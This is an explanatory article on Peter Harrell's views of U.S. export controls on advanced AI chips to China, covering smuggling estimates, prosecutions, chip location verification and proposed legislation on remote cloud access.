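# Peter Harrell on enforcing U.S. chip export controls: diversion, smuggling, remote access and the Bureau of Industry and Security

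## Harrell's view of the chip controls and how they are enforced

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used these controls to keep the most advanced artificial-intelligence chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licence applications and pursues violators. Peter Harrell, an American lawyer and former White House official, defended the design of the chip controls in 2024 and called for a long campaign to enforce them better.

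Harrell came to chip controls from work on sanctions. He was the State Department's deputy assistant secretary for counter threat finance and sanctions from 2012 to 2014, and senior director for international economics at the White House from January 2021 through 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Peter Harrell*. At the White House, he led the policy process for sanctions and export controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, according to ITIF's *Peter Harrell*. He was later a nonresident scholar at Carnegie and has since moved to the Council on Foreign Relations. He also practises law and advises companies on sanctions and trade compliance.

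### How a chip control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its authority. BIS publishes the level of performance above which a chip needs a licence. The requirement can apply even to a chip made in Taiwan, because BIS claims jurisdiction over many foreign goods that depend on U.S. technology. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to China applies to BIS, which judges the request under a stated policy. The applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while officials weigh each request on its merits under "case-by-case review".

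The seller must also check the buyer against the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled U.S. goods only under licence, and follow up on warning signs, such as a newly founded buyer with no evident use for the chips. BIS officers abroad can visit a buyer before a shipment or check afterwards that the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork, though in China they need the government's cooperation. A violator risks losing the right to export and paying a civil penalty of about $300,000 (the figure rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. Settlements can be far larger than the basic penalty because one case may cover many shipments. Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security* notes, for example, that BIS settled with a California semiconductor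 company for $252 million in February 2026.

### From Huawei to the H200

The first Trump administration targeted individual firms, starting in 2019 with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China as a whole. That rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with versions that had slower links, and in October 2023 BIS rewrote the test to cover them. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell below the new limit. The second Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers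 could buy the stronger H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the U.S. government. A BIS rule putting H200 licences under case-by-case review took effect on 15 January 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). BIS tightened policy again in November 2026 with a rule that the research firm Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), called the bureau's biggest technology control of Trump's second term.

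### Why Harrell thought the design sound

Harrell set out his case most fully in *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell* (2024), written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. He wrote that the chip controls since October 2022 "have the hallmarks of a successful export control strategy". They had a clear objective, to slow China's progress in semiconductors and AI, which both have military as well as civilian uses, and they focused on products that China could not readily make itself.

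The H20 chip illustrates how such a chokepoint works. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues, 2025), where Harrell also appeared, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security explained that China could not make the high-bandwidth memory inside the chip and that other controls prevented China from importing it.

The objective was less simple in practice than in Harrell's account. Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie fellow on the same podcast, described Biden officials as trying both to deny China the best chips and to keep selling it weaker ones, so that Chinese firms would have less reason to develop their own. These aims conflict, and officials argued throughout the administration about where to draw the line. After the H200 decision, even the policy's general direction became unclear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*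 (2026) found "mixed signals" about what the United States was trying to accomplish. Harrell was judging the policy as it stood in May 2024, and his view of its objective does not apply to what followed.

He also counted allied participation as a success. The Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking machines, adopted broadly similar controls, and companies in Taiwan and South Korea cooperated. Harrell conceded that the United States had moved before its allies and that the allies still allowed their citizens to service machines already in China. But he argued that allied governments sometimes won't act until they see the United States do so, and that acting first is acceptable if Washington has a plausible plan for getting them to follow. A year later, Egan worried about whether the allies would continue to take part. The United States had asked them to give up sales to China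 and was now letting Nvidia resume sales there in exchange for a share of the revenue.

Harrell called the repeated rewriting of the rules "a strength, not a weakness". Officials who start with a narrow control can find and close its gaps, and they lower the risk of unintended damage, which could be serious in an economy of China's size. The H20 is a fair test of this. Nvidia kept the chip's processing power under the limit but gave it very fast memory. The memory mattered less while developers needed advanced chips mainly to train models. Reasoning models, which came later, do much more of their computing while they answer a question, and fast memory is a great advantage for that work. Revision is only as fast as the officials doing it, and they closed this gap eighteen months after the 2023 revision, which is a long time in AI. The government reopened sales soon afterwards.

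Harrell thought a good China policy needed more than good chip controls. He wanted the government to look for similar chokepoints in the 18 fields on the White House list of critical and emerging technologies and in older military industries such as aerospace.

### Whole countries or named firms

In October 2022 the United States moved from entity-based chip controls, which apply to named organisations, to country-wide controls, which apply to every buyer in a country. Harrell regarded this as "an important strategic pivot". He reasoned that outsiders cannot easily see who owns or supplies whom in China, and that a firm that can legally buy a chip can pass it to one that cannot. He also argued that the Chinese government's policy of "civil-military fusion", which directs civilian technology towards military use, makes it hard to tell harmless customers from harmful ones.

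Harrell had made the same argument about American investment in Chinese technology companies at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in January 2024, *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might*. He favoured rules for whole sectors over sanctions on particular firms, because such sanctions would require the government to know in advance every Chinese firm that was problematic, which he called "a virtually impossible task". His example was SenseTime, a surveillance company that attracted American investors as early as 2017. The U.S. government did not understand until 2019 that the company was taking part in surveillance in Xinjiang. Harrell compared this with export controls, saying that after Washington restricted Huawei, China set up front companies to obtain what Huawei no longer could.

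Others at the hearing had seen the same problem. Michael McCaul, the committee's chairman, recalled a conversation with Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, about Chinese companies that reappear under another name the day after being listed. Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that Washington had put only about 68 companies on its list of forbidden investments, a tiny fraction of those involved in China's military modernisation.

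A country-wide control also blocks sales to harmless buyers, so it costs American sellers more than an entity-based one. It does not remove the need for lists, because a Chinese company can buy through an office in Singapore or Malaysia. Harrell recognized this and kept a place for entity-based controls as a way to reach Chinese companies in third countries, including those in Southeast Asia. Later events support his view. In May 2026, as Tolomia reported in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026), BIS issued guidance that firms with headquarters or a parent company in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. In November it added seven Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List. The two kinds of control now work together, and the problem of identifying who is behind a buyer has shifted from China to its neighbours.

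### The gap between announcement and effect

Buyers who learn that a control is coming have a strong incentive to order early, so Harrell advised the United States and its allies to keep the time between signalling a control and applying it as short as possible.

Harrell gave two examples of Chinese companies buying ahead of controls. The first Trump administration signalled its 2020 controls on Huawei well in advance, and Huawei used the time to stockpile Western chips. Harrell cited a May 2020 *Nikkei Asia* report that the company had a two-year reserve of the most important American ones. In 2023, Chinese chipmakers sped up their purchases of manufacturing equipment in the months before Japanese and Dutch controls took effect. Harrell noted that the benefit fades as stockpiles run down, but AI moves so fast that a year or two of supply may cover the period that matters most.

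Officials can act more quickly by instructing a single seller privately, which gives its customers little time to stock up. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that Biden officials hoped to act before Chinese companies could acquire Nvidia's H100. In August 2022 they privately told Nvidia that the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, now needed a licence. This method suits a market that one American company dominates, but it works much less well for chipmaking tools, which come from several countries.

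Two of Harrell's recommendations conflict here. The 2023 stockpiling happened because Japan and the Netherlands followed the United States months later, a delay that usually results from acting first and persuading allies afterwards. Frequent revision has a similar effect, since buyers who expect the rules to tighten every autumn will stock up beforehand. Harrell does not resolve the conflict in his testimony. The best available answer is probably to settle the terms with allies in private and publish the rules together, which takes more diplomatic work than either course alone.

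### Do the controls backfire?

The discussion so far assumes that the controls are worth enforcing, but many analysts disagree. A month before BIS issued the October 2022 rule, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) had already warned that overzealous limits on older chipmaking equipment would hurt American firms and might do little to hold back Chinese innovation.

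The strongest version of the argument is that an American company shut out of China loses revenue that would have paid for research, while its Chinese customers buy from Huawei instead, giving Huawei money, manufacturing experience and demanding users. On this view, the Chinese product eventually becomes good enough that Washington loses the chokepoint and the influence that came with it. Winter-Levy put the revenue that Nvidia had to write off when it lost H20 sales in 2025 at around $15 billion. CSIS's *Export Controls* holds that the controls have led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency in chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly capable model at far lower cost than its American rivals, and attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data rather than access to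 the best chips.

Harrell granted much of this in 2024. He agreed that money spent on compliance does not go into research, that a company that loses a market will not build a factory to serve it, and that if Washington acts alone too often, foreign firms will design American parts out of their products. But he thought people could give these costs too much weight. A war over Taiwan would cost the world economy trillions of dollars, so a control that helped prevent one would be worth many lost sales. He also expected China's share of semiconductor sales to fall as electronics manufacturing moved elsewhere. About 29 percent of the world's semiconductors are sold in China, but a large share of those go into products that China assembles and exports. He proposed that BIS set up a unit of economists to estimate what its controls cost.

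The reply is stronger on lost sales than on substitution. The point about re-exported electronics holds for phones and laptops but hardly for AI chips, which Chinese companies install in data centres and keep. The comparison with Taiwan works only if the controls make war less likely. Harrell doubted that the threat of sanctions would deter Beijing, but he hoped that a weaker Chinese military would. He said more about substitution at the House hearing, where he assumed that China would try to build the forbidden tools and designs itself and urged Congress to stop American investors from helping. If TBPN's *Former Biden White House official Peter Harrell* (2025), a condensed account of an interview, is accurate, he credited Nvidia's Jensen Huang with a coherent argument for keeping China dependent on American chips, though he did not adopt it.

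Later evidence mostly supports the claim that the controls hurt. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes equipment shortages that caused severe bottlenecks and low yields of usable chips at Chinese chipmakers. Winter-Levy cited the Trump administration's own estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 AI chips a year, compared with millions from Nvidia, and said that nearly every Chinese AI company named access to chips as its main obstacle. Feith (2026) argued in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that China's best AI chips were falling further behind American ones, in significant part because of the controls. DeepSeek is also an awkward example for critics of the controls, since Egan said it was generally understood to have trained on Nvidia chips that reached China before the controls took hold or through smuggling.

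It is harder to establish whether the controls also hastened Chinese substitution. The H200 decision was close to an experiment, because if American restrictions had driven Chinese buyers to Huawei, lifting them should have brought some back. Yet Nvidia had not sold a single H200 in China by 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). This was partly because of Washington's own conditions, but Beijing was also restricting imports to protect its chip industry. The lack of sales makes it less likely that China can be kept dependent on American chips. The controls may still have contributed to this, since four years of them may have persuaded Beijing never to rely on those chips again. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* points out that Chinese policy already sought technological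 self-reliance, which suggests that the controls reinforced an existing aim more than they created one.

Rhodium Group's projections can be used to estimate how much strict controls would have to speed up Chinese chip production to cancel their own benefit. The projections compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington enforces its controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences, the American lead in 2030 is 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 times if it grows fast. If Washington instead lets Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies, the lead is 5 times with slow growth and 3 times with fast growth. Strict controls therefore leave the United States further ahead at either pace of Chinese production. They gain nothing by 2030 only if they themselves turn slow Chinese growth into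 fast growth, in which case the lead is 5 times under both policies. Even then, strict enforcement would have widened the lead to 12 times in 2027, and the value of that temporary gain depends on how much AI changes in the meantime.

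## Diversion and smuggling: Harrell's remedies and the evidence

Diversion is the movement of a controlled good from its declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one. Diversion of AI chips was already a large business when Harrell testified in May 2024. Gregory Allen told the House science committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that industry sources had described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. Harrell drew his remedies mainly from the controls that the United States and its allies imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine.

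### Harrell's three proposals

Harrell's most ambitious proposal was a long campaign to improve exporters' compliance, similar to the one that changed sanctions enforcement after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The U.S. Treasury and the world's big banks spent years on that effort. Banks checked their customers more closely and built systems to spot suspicious payments, report them and, where appropriate, stop them. Harrell wanted companies to strengthen their internal compliance, companies and the government to share more information with each other, and the offices that run export controls to have enough money.

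The main objection is that exporters are not much like banks. A bank sees each payment that passes through it, but a chipmaker may know little about what happens to its chips after the first sale, which is often to a company that builds servers. Banks also risked larger penalties. The French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for violating U.S. sanctions, more than thirty times the chip-equipment settlement that BIS reached in February 2026. However, Nvidia designs most of the chips that matter here, so a change there has more effect than a change at any one bank.

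Nvidia has recently begun to do some of what Harrell asked. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, formed a board committee on export controls, and deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to detect smuggling. He said that no company could stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the government. Nvidia made these changes under considerable pressure. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that House members had questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours two days before his Senate testimony.

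Harrell's second proposal was secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign firms or banks for dealing with a target even where U.S. rules do not otherwise bind them. His model was Executive Order 14114 of December 2023, which lets the Treasury sanction banks in third countries that facilitate sales of dual-use goods to Russia. A Turkish bank may have no duties under American export law, but it needs access to dollars and so has a reason to refuse payments for such sales. Harrell suggested that the president or Congress create a similar power for chips. It would apply to companies in countries outside the U.S.-backed controls if they sell advanced chips or chipmaking machines to China, and to the institutions that help them.

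His evidence that the order worked was thin, and he presented it cautiously. Chinese exports to Russia appeared to have fallen modestly in early 2024 after rising for most of 2023, but a few months of total trade figures cannot show what happened to dual-use goods. The larger objection is that banks in third countries could afford to give up their Russian business but few could afford to give up China, and sanctions on a big Chinese bank would disrupt ordinary trade and invite retaliation. The power would be most useful where a foreign government refuses to act or the seller's goods fall outside BIS's jurisdiction, and would add little against smugglers of American chips whom prosecutors can already reach.

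Harrell's third proposal was for companies and the government to develop tracking tags with "kill switches", so that someone could locate a diverted item and disable it remotely. His examples were spare parts for Russia's Boeing and Airbus aircraft and chipmaking machines bound for China. He did not propose tags for AI chips. A thief can remove a tag from a part, and a remote shut-off is dangerous in an aircraft and would attract hackers in any product. In August 2025, Nvidia cited the hacking risk when it argued against kill switches in its own chips. The idea suits chipmaking machines better, because they are few, large and need regular servicing.

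### The parts in Russian weapons

Harrell supported the compliance campaign with figures from a January 2024 report by the Kyiv School of Economics. Experts had examined 2,800 different foreign components from Russian weapons found in Ukraine. Western firms accounted for 95 percent of them and Chinese firms for about 4 percent. Harrell took this as some evidence that stopping smuggling and improving compliance at Western firms "could be at least as important as" cracking down on suppliers in third countries such as China.

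The figures do not support that comparison, because a component's brand identifies the company that designed it, not the one that sold it to Russia. A European chipmaker might sell a component to a distributor in Shenzhen, which sells it to a trader in Hong Kong, which ships it to Moscow. The component counts as Western, even though only people in China knew where it was going. Harrell recognized part of this problem, noting that Western firms had probably made many of the components in third countries, including China, where they "disappeared into shadowy networks of middlemen". If so, the 95 percent includes many goods that only a crackdown in third countries would have stopped.

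A smaller problem is that the 2,800 figure seems, from its wording, to count distinct types of component, so a rare part would count as much as one that Russia buys by the million. Some of the components may also have already been in Russian warehouses before the 2022 controls.

The same Ukrainian report has more useful trade figures. The controls sharply cut Russia's imports of "battlefield goods" and "critical components" in 2022, but much of the effect wore off as Russia found new suppliers. By late 2023, imports of battlefield goods were still about 10 percent below their pre-war level, and imports of critical components about 29 percent below. Harrell wrote that Russia had turned to China, Turkey and a handful of other countries for replacements, which is a better argument for his secondary sanctions than for his compliance campaign.

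AI chips also differ from many missile parts, which are cheap and sell in enormous numbers through distributors. The servers in the largest American smuggling case cost around $31,000 per chip, on the figures below, so a seller can afford to check on each chip.

### How many AI chips have reached China

Researchers have had to infer the scale of chip smuggling from indictments, press investigations and advertisements. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist did this for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives their range for 2024 as 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a central estimate of about 140,000.

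Some of the evidence came from CNAS's search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. Taking the sellers' claims at face value, CNAS calculated a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS's model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. Plausible values run from 38 to 150 vendors and from 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The lowest values give fewer than 8,000 chips a year and the highest give 1.8 million, which helps explain why the model's range is wide.

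Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate through the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. It estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Even the low figure exceeds the roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents in H20 chips that China bought legally before the April 2025 ban.

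Epoch AI reached the figure by combining two estimates, one of diversion and one of resale. For the diversion estimate, it added up the chips in known cases and allegations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total for claims that might be false or shipments that might never have arrived, and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The resale estimate used a version of the CNAS vendor model and came to about 700,000. The combined figure gives more weight to the diversion estimate, which is based partly on indictments.

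The estimate has two main weaknesses. First, nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumed 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A 25 percent share means multiplying the known cases by four, while an 80 percent share means multiplying them by only 1.25. Second, almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 comes from just two cases, the Super Micro prosecution and the allegations about a Singapore cloud company called Megaspeed.

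The Megaspeed figure is the less reliable of the two. It comes from Bloomberg's reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing chips are not necessarily in China. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

The similarity between the CNAS and Epoch AI estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chinese importers have little reason to hide the goods at home, since selling controlled chips is legal there. Countries often record the same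 trade differently for innocent reasons, especially when goods pass through a port on the way elsewhere. Still, if the whole $3.2 billion gap were AI servers at the Super Micro price, it would represent about 100,000 chips moving through Malaysia.

By December 2026 even Nvidia, the main seller, no longer disputed that smuggling was happening. Mollman reported that Huang told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. The amount remains uncertain, and "several hundred thousand H100-equivalents" is about as precise an estimate as the present evidence allows.

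### What the courts have established

Convictions cover far fewer chips than the estimates of smuggling do. In Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the US Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The share that was only attempted is unknown, and Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from the case as having reached China. Prosecutors also charged two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, though the charges are not findings of guilt (Arnold & Porter, 2025).

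The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a California manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a sales manager, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and prosecutors say Chang remains at large in Taiwan. The company is not a defendant.

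Sun's plea leaves little doubt that there was a scheme, but it does not prove that Liaw is guilty or that $2.5 billion of goods reached China. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went on to China, but it specifies only $510 million worth that arrived there, in April and May 2025.

Newer cases are still only accusations. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of a technology company's owner on a three-count indictment. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 advanced servers had entered China. As the Taiwanese case shows, a cooperating government can do enforcement work that American sanctions would do badly.

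The smuggling generally follows a pattern familiar from sanctions cases, with buyers that look legitimate, transit through Southeast Asia, and altered labels. Better checks on customers would catch some of it. But the Super Micro indictment alleges that people inside and close to the seller deceived its compliance staff, a problem Harrell's comparison with banks does not address. To stop dishonest sales, and not only careless ones, a compliance department needs the independence to overrule anyone who earns money from the order, however senior.

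### Sales that were not smuggling

Chinese companies also obtained computing power without smuggling. The H20 purchases were lawful, and renting chips in foreign data centres was generally lawful too. Epoch AI's estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes rented chips.

Sales to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies are harder to classify. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 requires a licence for these sales. Tolomia described the guidance as closing a loophole, but whether one existed is disputed. One view is that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary was free to buy chips until the guidance. The other is that the requirement dates from October 2023, when BIS extended its chip licensing to buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even in countries where sales otherwise needed no licence.

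The text of the 2023 rule favours the second view, but later events made the rules less clear to sellers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule for chip exports worldwide, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule.

The remedy depends on whether the rules had a gap. If they did, a seller who openly shipped chips to such a subsidiary in 2025 acted lawfully, and only a new rule could have prevented the sale. If they did not, the seller broke a rule that officials failed to enforce, and Harrell's compliance campaign was the right remedy. A tracking tag would not have helped in either case, because the chips stayed at the location listed in the paperwork.

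Licensing rules that vary by country could also hide smuggling. In a Los Angeles case, prosecutors said that the declared destinations, Malaysia and Singapore, required no licence at the time, so the papers looked valid when the goods left. BIS therefore had no licence application to examine. In November 2026 it began to change this by requiring licences for five countries.

### Location checks, audits and rewards

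The Chip Security Act is the closest proposal in Congress to Harrell's tags, but it covers chips, which he left out. It centres on location verification, a technical check that a chip is still where its licence says it should be. In one version, a server at a known site sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip in 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip is not in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than light would allow.

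This has an advantage over a tag because nobody can peel it off. But it works only if the secret key stays secret, and a chip that does not respond may be in China or just unplugged. The check also cannot recover a chip, and unlike Harrell's proposal, it need not disable one. Its value is early warning. The alleged Super Micro scheme ran from about October 2023 until at least December 2025. A seller who learned in the first months that delivered servers had stopped responding could have halted further shipments.

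Industry's main objection has been feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for government audits. That makes the industry's objection hard to sustain for honest customers, though a check that works against a dishonest owner is harder to engineer.

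The bill may not require the signal. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits, and gives it up to a year after enactment to impose one. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the long deadlines and to the word "periodic" in the passage on audits. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection to "periodic" is a good one, because an owner who expects an audit has time to prepare.

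In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the company's inspectors counted 2,107 non-working stand-ins as servers in August 2025, and that Sun and others prepared a similar deception for a Commerce Department inspection that December. EconoTimes reports an allegation that one auditor was away during the company's count, staying with a buyer. Export audits by people independent of both seller and buyer would remove that conflict of interest. They would not be enough by themselves, because an independent auditor could also count servers without checking that they work. An auditor who arrives without notice and makes each machine answer a signed request would be much harder to fool, so audits and location checks work better together, though the committee's text allows either one alone. The usual objections to audits are their cost and the reluctance of foreign governments and data-centre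 owners to admit inspectors enforcing American rules.

Congress has not yet enacted the Chip Security Act. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put it and two other China measures into the annual defence bill, a step Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Congressional leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval needed to attach them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so enactment looks likely.

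The other two bills in the package are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act pursues, by different means, part of what Harrell wanted from secondary sanctions. It would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls and would restrict sales and servicing of machines from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The objection is that it puts pressure on the allies whose cooperation Harrell counted as one of the policy's successes. Negotiators have already softened the bill, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned from doing so.

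Whistleblower rewards would encourage people inside smuggling networks to report them. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would have BIS pay informants out of the fines it collects. A large scheme needs brokers, warehouse workers and sales staff, and any of them may know more than an inspector could learn in a day. Of the remedies here, only this one fits cases where the seller's own people are suspects, and it needs no new technology. Its main weakness is that BIS can pay a reward only if it collects a fine, which it can't do from a shell company with an empty bank account. An informant in China also takes a serious personal risk for money that may arrive years later, if at all. Rewards will also attract poor tips, which BIS staff must read. The Act is not among the three bills that leaders agreed to attach to the defence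 bill.

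## Remote access to chips in other countries

Location checks and audits do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips without moving them. Remote access means using controlled chips over a network, usually by paying a data centre for time on them. The customer sends in code and data and downloads the result, which may be a finished AI model. Harrell did not raise the subject in his written testimony of May 2024 or when commissioners questioned him, according to the transcript in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024). That record is too limited to establish his view.

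### Why renting was legal

American export rules cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. In each case, someone has to send or hand over a chip, software or technical know-how, or put it to a new use. A customer who rents a chip remotely never receives it, so BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This meant a Shanghai company could lawfully use thousands of H100s in Malaysia even though it could not import any.

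The U.S. government's powers depend on where the data centre is. A data centre in a third country must import its American chips, and BIS can attach conditions to the export licence, including limits on who may rent the chips. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that BIS had not historically used this power. It would also have been of little use in Malaysia, where BIS enforced no general licence requirement. A data centre in Virginia buys its chips inside the United States, so BIS has no export to license, even if the buyer is a foreign company's subsidiary.

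Most of the known rentals are in third countries. Tan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s, and Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Much less is known about Chinese customers of data centres in the United States. Tan suspects that they exist but most Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere, because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home.

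### Should Washington restrict rentals?

Supporters of restriction argue that a model trained on rented chips is just as capable as one trained on chips the developer owns. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, require the chip to be physically present, but training a model or analysing intelligence does not. The Institute for Security and Technology called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the hardware. Renting also weakens the U.S. position in negotiations, because China has less reason to make concessions for the H200 if its companies can use the newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

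Those who urge caution reply that the United States can later cut off access to rented chips, unlike chips that have been sold. Tan says Washington can use cloud controls only once, and warns against using them for a small early gain. But if Washington waits, the customer keeps whatever it has already trained. If AI is advancing quickly, a cut-off in 2028 won't affect a model that a Chinese company downloaded in 2026.

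Restricting remote access could also put money at risk. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity on contracts of five to seven years. Checking customers costs money, and data centre operators that find American rules too burdensome may eventually buy Chinese chips. That objection is weak for now because Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to export, but it will become stronger as their production grows. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* adds that such restrictions would probably limit AI development in the United States as well.

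American law lets the government collect information from U.S. cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so Chinese customers of those providers may reveal something about what they are building. This potential intelligence is a reason to treat American providers differently from, say, a Malaysian one, over which Washington has much less power. But if Washington blocks remote access only to chips abroad, Chinese companies can move their work to data centres in the United States, so Tan favours blocking both together. Rhodium Group's projections suggest that the United States could lose much of its lead in computing power if it leaves remote access to American data centres open.

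### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over both routes. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Wise (2026) explains in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* that the bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to add remote access to the three events that BIS already regulates. The bill covers a foreign person's access, through the internet or a cloud service, to an item under American export jurisdiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS could then require a licence for the access itself and penalize a provider that sold access without one.

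The bill would apply where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. It would not ban any rental directly, and BIS would have to decide which chips and customers meet that test. The breadth of this power worries cloud companies because most of their foreign customers use the cloud for routine tasks such as storing files or streaming video.

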